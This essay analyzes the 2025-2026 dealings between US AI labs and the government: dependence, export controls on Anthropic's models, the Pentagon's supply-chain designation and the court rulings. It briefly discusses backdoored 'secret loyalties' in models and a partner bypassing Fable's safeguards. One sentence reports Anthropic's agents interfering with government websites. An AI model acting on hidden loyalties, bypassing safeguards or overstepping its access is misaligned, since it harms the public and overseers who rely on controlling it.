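The most ambitious remedy is AI that refuses unlawful orders. Today's military systems follow instructions and leave human operators to judge whether an order is legal. Davidson and colleagues want autonomous systems to make some of those judgments themselves. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be sent against a domestic uprising.

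Deciding what the system should do is difficult when the law is unclear, for example when a president and a court disagree about which orders are legal. Davidson and colleagues consider three answers and find a danger in each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writer gains too much power. If it defers to a committee or a court, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it might act on a loophole nobody foresaw. They recommend testing models on a very large number of strange and disputed cases before deployment.

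Outsiders also need to verify that models refuse unlawful orders. A lab could train a model to refuse them but secretly train in an exception for its chief executive or for a president. Davidson and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to see the training data and the model's internal workings, and they want security rules that bind even the most senior executives.

The blog essay *When Power Writes the Rules* criticizes such proposals more broadly. Amodei has suggested preventing the domestic use of autonomous weapons, closing loopholes in surveillance law and giving citizens AI legal help against the government. The essay argues that these measures address the abuse of power but ignore how AI creates that power. The criticism is fair to a point, but it applies less to the coup report, which also proposes to spread access to AI and authority over its development.

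The safety argument implies a practical weakness in the coup report's remedies. Most of them require the government to impose rules on the companies, or the companies to insist on limits the government does not want. If the two sides have become reluctant to challenge each other, neither is likely to do so without outside pressure. Davidson and colleagues seek that pressure from legislators, independent auditors, employees with legal whistleblower protections, and the self-interest of leaders who cannot be sure they would benefit from a coup.

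## How much each side needed the other

The first premise of the safety argument is that the companies and the state need each other. It is the easiest of the five premises to check, because contracts, revenues and licenses leave records. Those records suggest that each lab badly needed the federal government, while the government needed the AI industry but could usually have managed without any one lab.

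### Measuring dependence

The usual rule for judging dependence comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). The more one party wants what another controls, and the fewer other ways it has to get it, the more it depends on that other party. Emerson defined A's power over B as B's dependence on A. The amount of money that changes hands can be a misleading measure of dependence. For example, a hospital with a single oxygen supplier depends heavily on that supplier even if oxygen is a tiny part of its budget.

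Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, argued that researchers who used Emerson's rule had conflated mutual dependence, which is the sum of the two sides' dependence, with power imbalance, which is the difference. Suppose one could score dependence from 0 to 10. If a lab and a government each score 6, their mutual dependence is 12 and the imbalance is zero, so each would hesitate to break with the other. If the lab scores 9 and the government 3, mutual dependence is still 12, but the imbalance is 6, and the government can credibly threaten to walk away.

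Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction on mergers between American public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mergers were more common where the firms' industries depended on each other and less common where one side dominated, presumably because a dominant firm already gets good terms and has little reason to share control. A merger is only loosely similar to a president's dealings with a lab, but the finding suggests that high mutual dependence should favor collusion, while a large imbalance should produce more coercion.

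Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the two sides also hold different kinds of power. States can coerce firms and control their markets and infrastructure. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, and they have expertise that regulators lack. The table applies Emerson's rule to each channel between the two sides. Its last column is a judgment, since nobody has measured these quantities directly.

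| Channel | What the labs wanted, and their alternatives | What officials wanted, and their alternatives | Who depended more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchases | A small part of sales; many private customers | AI tools for staff; several suppliers | Neither, heavily |
| Permits and federal land | Power and sites quickly; private land for most projects | A fast build-out; many builders | The labs, moderately |
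| Chip exports | Licenses for sites abroad; no other source | Foreign sales of American technology; few chipmakers besides Nvidia | Nvidia and its foreign customers |
| Release of new models | Freedom to sell them; no other country to move to | Early warning of dangerous abilities; only the developer has the model | The labs for income, officials for information |
| Designations | Continued business with military contractors; only the courts | Reliable suppliers; other labs | The labs |
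| Investment and publicity | The president's goodwill; no substitute | Growth and good news; few industries as large | Roughly even for the whole industry |

A lab cannot easily escape the US government by moving abroad. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

The government's greatest need was economic growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised Barack Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have helped other industries make up part of the difference. Trump therefore had good reason to fear a slump in AI spending, but much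 less reason to care whether OpenAI or Google did the spending.

### A contract against a year's revenue

The Pentagon's June 2025 agreement with OpenAI had a ceiling of $200 million. At the end of that year, OpenAI put its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at more than $20 billion. Bloomberg reported about $9 billion for Anthropic, which had an agreement with the same ceiling. If the Pentagon had spent each full amount within a year, the shares would have been:

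- OpenAI: $200 million / $20 billion = 1%
- Anthropic: $200 million / $9 billion = 2.2%

Both figures are too high. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, which halves its share to 1.1%. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, or about 0.01% of the company's annualized revenue. Losing such a contract would have had little effect on a lab's finances.

Other federal powers could do much more damage. When the Commerce Department began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia told investors to expect about $8 billion less revenue in the following quarter, which is 40 times the Pentagon ceiling. Delays to data centers are expensive too. The first two buildings at Abilene cost about $7.8 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. If the owners had borrowed all of it at 8% a year, a six-month delay would have cost them $312 million in interest. Federal officials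 had little say over Abilene but have a great deal over a site on federal land.

The government's strongest leverage over a lab is the power to stop it from selling a model. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was earning about $25 million a day, so in eight days without any sales it would have lost as much as the full ceiling of its Pentagon contract. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's restrictions kept Anthropic's two best models offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic could still sell its older models, so it lost less than this arithmetic implies, but it also had far more at stake than in 2025. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and investors had last valued it at more than $900 billion, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

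So permissions gave the government far more leverage than purchases did. But a Pentagon agreement is worth more than its price. It can lead to larger contracts, and it shows cautious private customers that the military trusts the product. A lab that loses one can also be designated a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was in 2026, which puts its business with other military contractors at risk.

### The quarrel between Trump and Musk

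In June 2025 President Trump fell out publicly with Elon Musk, who owned one of the labs, after Musk attacked his tax and spending bill. The dispute was a rough test of how much the state depended on Musk. On June 5 Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that his rocket company, SpaceX, would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft, then withdrew the threat within hours. Dragon was the only American craft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, because Boeing's alternative had failed to bring its crew home the year before. Shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, fell by about 14% that day, reducing its market value by roughly $150 billion.

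Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that they had concluded that most of the contracts were vital to the Pentagon and NASA and that the government could not cancel them. As Emerson's rule predicts, even an angry president could not easily punish SpaceX, because the government badly wanted launches and no one else could supply enough of them.

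Musk's AI company, xAI, was much easier to replace. On July 23 Trump's press secretary said she did not think he wanted agencies to do business with it. But xAI kept the Pentagon agreement it had signed that month, and in September it won its deal to sell cheap software to civilian agencies. The government's dependence on xAI cannot explain this leniency, since three other labs were selling similar products. Trump and Musk had stopped attacking each other by then, and procurement officials may never have been told to exclude xAI. A president can punish a lab that is easy to replace, but he won't necessarily do so.

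The government gained more alternatives in 2026. By May the Pentagon had agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and a start-up called Reflection, according to Vedomosti's *CNBC* (2026), a Russian summary of Western press reports. In July SpaceX was discussing a deal worth several billion dollars to provide data centers on military land. If the deal went through, the armed forces would depend on Elon Musk's companies for computing as well as launches.

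### OpenAI and the federal backstop

The labs' dependence on the government became clear on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that banks, private investors and perhaps the government could help finance the company's chips. OpenAI had agreed to spend about $1.4 trillion on data centers over eight years, and its annualized revenue was around $20 billion. Friar mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that the Treasury would repay lenders if the borrower could not. Lenders would then lend more at lower rates.

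David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, refused the next day. "There will be no federal bailout for AI," he wrote, adding that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that others would replace any that failed. He doubted that anyone had asked for a bailout, but said the administration wanted to make permits and power easier to get. Friar had already withdrawn the word "backstop". Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, but had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

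Sacks justified the refusal by pointing to alternatives, in effect applying Emerson's rule. His view of the labs also agrees with a memo leaked in 2023 and cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, in which a Google engineer argued that no AI company had a lasting advantage over the rest.

Refusing the guarantee was easy in 2025 because the company had just disowned the idea. Sacks's reasoning would also fail if several labs got into trouble together, as they might if investors lost faith in AI generally. The government would then have to decide whether to rescue an industry that had been driving economic growth. It rescued banks in 2008 because so many were failing at once.

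### When a side bargain lasts

An unwritten bargain of the kind Tirole described lasts only while each party expects to gain more by going on than by cheating. Game theorists express this as

g/(1 − δ) ≥ d

Here g is what a party gains from the bargain in each period, compared with having no bargain, and d is the one-time gain from breaking it. The discount factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how much the party values the next period's gain compared with this one's, allowing for the chance that the bargain will have ended by then. The left side is the sum of all future gains, g + δg + δ²g and so on, which equals g/(1 − δ). The condition assumes that a party that breaks the bargain gets nothing more from it afterward, and it must hold separately for the company and for the official.

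In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a lab secretly lets officials use its model in ways its public terms forbid, in return for faster licenses. The bargain is worth $100 million a year to the lab. If the lab exposed it and refused to continue, grateful customers would bring in a one-time $600 million. The lab values a dollar next year at 95 cents and thinks the bargain has a 95% chance of surviving each year, so its discount factor δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The lab keeps quiet because the bargain is then worth $100 million / 0.0975, or about $1.03 billion, which is more than it would gain by exposing it.

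An approaching election lowers δ because the officials may lose their posts or come under investigation. If the yearly chance of survival falls to 80%, δ drops to 0.76 and the bargain is worth only $417 million, so the lab does better by talking. The break-even value of δ in this example is 1 − 100/600, or about 0.83.

That calculation exaggerates the effect of a single election, since it applies the higher risk to every future year. If the chance of survival is 80% for one year and then returns to 95%, the bargain is still worth about $880 million and the lab stays in it. The lab would leave only if the election had nearly an even chance of ending the arrangement. A midterm election leaves the president in office, so it mainly affects δ by putting his opponents in charge of congressional investigations. A known final date is more damaging, because neither side has a future to protect in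 the last period. Both expect cheating then, so they have no reason to hold back in the period before. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the bargain could survive if both sides expected a friendly successor.

The value of g depends on how much each side needs the other. It is large for a lab that can get licenses nowhere else and small for an official who can turn to four other labs. In a lopsided relationship, the more dependent party will therefore keep its word, while the less dependent one is tempted to break the bargain or demand better terms. If the labs were as replaceable as Sacks claimed, officials should have pressured them in 2026 more often than they kept secret promises to them.

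### The June order and the talk of equity

Officials began to use their leverage seriously after Anthropic showed what Mythos could do to computer systems. They drafted an order on early government access to such models, and in late May they invited AI executives to the Oval Office to see Trump sign it. As Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had already left his post, lobbied against the order overnight. Trump canceled the ceremony and said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

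He signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section on this process authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. The administration's stated purpose was to protect government and private computer systems without burdening innovation.

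Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that an early draft of the order had allowed 90 days of government access and the companies had wanted 14. Altman said the result "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also praised it. Ordinary lobbying shaped this security policy. The men who got a presidential ceremony canceled overnight clearly had influence, but they gained only a short delay and fewer days of government access.

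One clause allows more room for favors by letting the government and the developer choose together which trusted partners get a model early. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that the order provides no criteria for the choice.

Three days after signing, Trump told reporters he had spoken to AI executives about a "partnership" that could make the public "rich". His administration was considering a public stake in the industry, like the one it had taken in Intel. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that this surprised some of the leading firms. Their surprise suggests that those firms had not already agreed to a bargain. It is not enough to show coercion either, because Trump attached no public threat to the idea. But a government that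 owned shares in the labs would profit from their growth and lose money when it restrained them, so each side would depend more on the other.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Ten days after the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a compulsory one. The company had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with its hacking abilities blocked, to the public. The order required a license before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

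The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government acted because a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, which is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so the warning seems unlikely to have been a ploy against a competitor. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt almost all new models. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair process set out in statute, and said this action did not meet that requirement.

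Whether this was coercion or security policy depends partly on whether the law allowed it. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and on a rule about goods that foreign military intelligence services might use. The law firm Mayer Brown found several weaknesses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology.
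- In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
- The intelligence rule concerns particular countries such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Mayer Brown thought public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

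On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's cofounder Tom Brown had reportedly replaced Amodei as its lead negotiator. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that suggests licensing, which the June 2 order had disclaimed. Neither side said what had changed technically, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a flaw or only because its relationship with the government had improved.

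The restriction had a real security rationale, but it could only help temporarily. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to let anyone download it. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated 32-step break-in, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six or seven.

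In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which both sides considered about as capable as Mythos, to a small group of government-approved partners. Altman told his staff that officials were clearing access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen Anthropic withdraw two models, which made the request hard to refuse.

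OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration than Anthropic, yet it still could not launch its model freely. This is evidence against a bargain in which the White House protected OpenAI. OpenAI did receive a polite request, while Anthropic received an order with penalties. But Anthropic had already released Fable to the public and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so the difference may reflect timing as much as favor.

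The June measures look like security policy that officials carried out coercively. No one has shown that they demanded anything unrelated to security in return for relief. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a political committee that campaigns for AI safety, called the approach to Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Companies have strong reason to seek the personal goodwill of officials who act that way.

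### The trusted partner list

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their most powerful hacking models. In July the administration opened Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June order had called for. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was now dictating which companies got the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approved releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, noted that the White House called participation voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed.

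The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that a place on the list may have become one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A bank on the list can get ahead of both attackers and competitors.

Giving defenders a head start makes sense for security, and the coup report had recommended something similar. The danger is that officials and labs could trade favors when choosing who gets it. A lab could press for its best customers and officials for their political friends, and each could accept the other's names, to the detriment of companies left off the list. As with Tirole's hidden favors, outsiders would struggle to prove this because there is no stated rule to check the choice against. No such trade has come to light, but this would be the easiest of the 2026 controls to turn into collusion. Publishing the criteria would remove much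 of the risk with little loss of security.

### The request about Britain's testing institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests many American models before release, with the companies' consent. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that an American official explained that the developers were American companies and the government wanted to secure its own systems first.

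Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organizations. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The administration's reason is ordinary, since governments often want to know about a weakness before telling even their allies. But the request removed an independent tester, which a company that wanted to hide a fault would have welcomed. In October the administration reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A collusive arrangement to keep foreign testers away would probably have lasted longer than a few weeks.

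### The accord, the FTC and the testing center

On September 29 Trump hosted a White House lunch for leading technology executives, including Amodei, Musk, Huang, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (by then the name of Musk's lab) signed a voluntary 308-word safety accord, which Trump called "almost a constitution". It commits them to safety protocols and internal teams that monitor their work. Press reports of the signing also listed an external auditor and a board committee.

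Trump also explained why he would not go further. He said that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that the race with China would have a winner and a loser, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Some of his guests were asking for more caution than he was. Amodei had called that month for the leading firms to slow down, and OpenAI had just delayed a model over its researchers' safety concerns.

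Of the 2026 measures, the accord comes closest to a bargain against the public interest. The companies got a promise of light regulation, and President Trump could tell voters that he had dealt with the dangers of AI. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the news agency AP that the companies were getting only "grace from this government", and that the accord lacks the guidelines for tests and public reports that Biden's voluntary commitments had included. But the text is public, all five frontier labs signed it, and Trump had opposed AI regulation since his campaign. The accord could just as well be a weak policy that he believed in and the companies accommodated. Soon afterward, when Anthropic disclosed that its agents had interfered with government websites, the White House told AP that notifying it of such events was "not optional".

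After the lunch, the FTC said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks before. The investigation weighs against the idea that the companies had bought protection. The agency had also taken similar steps under both presidents, opening an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023 and ordering several companies in 2025 to hand over information about chatbots and children. So far the investigation looks like ordinary law enforcement, but it would become coercion if officials offered to drop it in exchange for something unrelated. Trump made such an offer harder to rule out when he put Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the agency investigating the labs, on a new "Super Intelligence Force" whose stated purpose is to keep the United States dominant in AI.

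A similar overlap appeared in the government's testing of models. The Commerce Department's testing center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the department. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that White House aides had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The request may have been meant only to coordinate work on dangerous models, which the June order divided among several agencies. An informal reporting line also doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But if White House aides can both influence who gets a model early and direct the people who test it, a lab that has fallen out with them has no neutral office to appeal to inside the executive branch.

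## Competition and the courts as checks

A lab that has fallen out with the White House can still sue the government and sell to private customers. Anthropic did both in 2026, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude without limits. No other frontier lab has refused the government so openly, so this dispute is the main evidence on whether a lab can refuse.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

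The military was already using Claude when the dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account, describes two years of good relations. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. National security agencies had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one, and could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and support offensive hacking. But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision.

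In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and insisted that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Dario Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude could not yet operate them reliably, and a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address and might allow, so a promise to stay within the law didn't satisfy him. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

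On January 9 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. That month American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article that cites Al Jazeera. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which Michael did not name. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

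Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defense, to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to military systems and the other treated it as essential to them.

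### The announcements and the designations

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate.

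About an hour later, Hegseth went further and announced that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense. Taken literally, this could have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies whose data centers it rents, because they sell to the military too.

Afterward, on March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the supposed risk, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designation lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Officials had normally reserved the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove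 Claude.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon just hours after Trump and Hegseth had acted, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes. But Altman said that it also reflected OpenAI's own principles, which included no mass domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI published parts of the text and described several safeguards:

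- it would provide its models only through the cloud, and not on weapons or other equipment in the field;
- it would keep control of the software that screens what users ask the models to do;
- some of its employees with security clearances would stay involved;
- the contract would refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons.

Critics replied that most of this restated existing law. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

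Amodei told his staff in a memo, which The Information published, that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He had just lost the work to OpenAI, so he was not neutral. His complaint is strongest about the terms that follow existing law, because a lab that forbids only illegal uses has accepted what the Pentagon was asking for. It is weaker about the technical safeguards, because Anthropic could not enforce its own terms technically and had no direct view of how the military used Claude. OpenAI may therefore have more practical control than Anthropic ever did, though outsiders can't check this on classified networks.

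If OpenAI kept both exclusions in substance, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for requesting, which would suggest that it was really punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. If OpenAI did not keep them, the Pentagon found another lab to supply what Anthropic had refused to provide.

### The Pentagon's case

Officials and their supporters first argued that the president is accountable to voters for commanding the armed forces and Anthropic is not. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only brief for the government in the appeals court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor who can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even without any intent to sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar argument in April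 when he wrote that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would work when needed. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack may not have time to call. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

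Justice Department lawyers added that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would inspect hardware, and that military testers might miss a hidden change if Anthropic put one into a future version. Such a change would resemble the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues warned about, and it is a reasonable worry with any lab. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, but said Anthropic was different because officials no longer trusted the company.

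Finally, the Pentagon could not solve its problem just by ending its own contract, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell. Michael made this point on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and that many of the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons. The restrictions he listed are much broader than the two that both courts described.

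These are good reasons for the military not to rely on Claude, and Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to private companies. But these reasons don't explain why a firm that sells boots to the Army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in May that a government that disliked the product could choose not to buy it, as reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

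### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under the newer one to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The statutes are similar, but a few differences in wording proved decisive.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
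| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Milder measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
| Advance notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Yes, unless national security is urgent |
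| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, by 2 to 1 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco appointed by Biden, heard the first case. It covered the measure taken under the older statute, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She provisionally blocked all three on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and in August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim.

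For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found the motive in what officials wrote. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

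The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Its lawyers undermined this defense by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what contract it had signed. If that was the danger, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed it, so the refusal could not fully explain the government's actions. Lin also pointed out that both exclusions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and approved it for sensitive work.

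She held that the statute is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The technical evidence also weakened the Pentagon's case. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and it can't change or shut off a model once it is running on a military system. The Pentagon tests every new version before using it. On March 17 Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. In a second statement to the court a week later, he mentioned only the risk from updates.

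Hegseth also skipped required steps. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth told congressional committees that no milder measure was reasonably available, but he did not discuss any. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to ban other companies' dealings with Anthropic. Lin also found that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the punishment, since officials had shown no urgency.

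Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from retaliation, but the Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts with the company and buy from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, reasoning that financial harm to one company weighed less than the harm of having judges manage military purchases during a war. In September it upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Trump appointed both Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao, who joined it.

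The case depended largely on the words "otherwise manipulate". Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a definition Anthropic's lawyers later quoted in a petition described by The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

1. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks.
2. That training controls how the product is designed and how it operates, so it is manipulation.
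3. The trained restrictions can stop Claude from doing what a government user asks, and had done so more than once.
4. The statute concerns what a supplier does to a product and not why, so it makes no difference that Anthropic acted in good faith.

The two disputed exclusions were contract terms, but Katsas thought Anthropic could enforce such terms through training. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defense system using Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

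According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he agreed with Lin that "adversary" and "subvert" in the older statute suggest hostile intent, and thought she had reasonably found none. He also accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. He held that because the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, it could give Anthropic its hearing after the decision. He treated the missed procedural steps as harmless, since an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

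Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the Pentagon acted over a contract term it considered essential. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation for years, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published his views.

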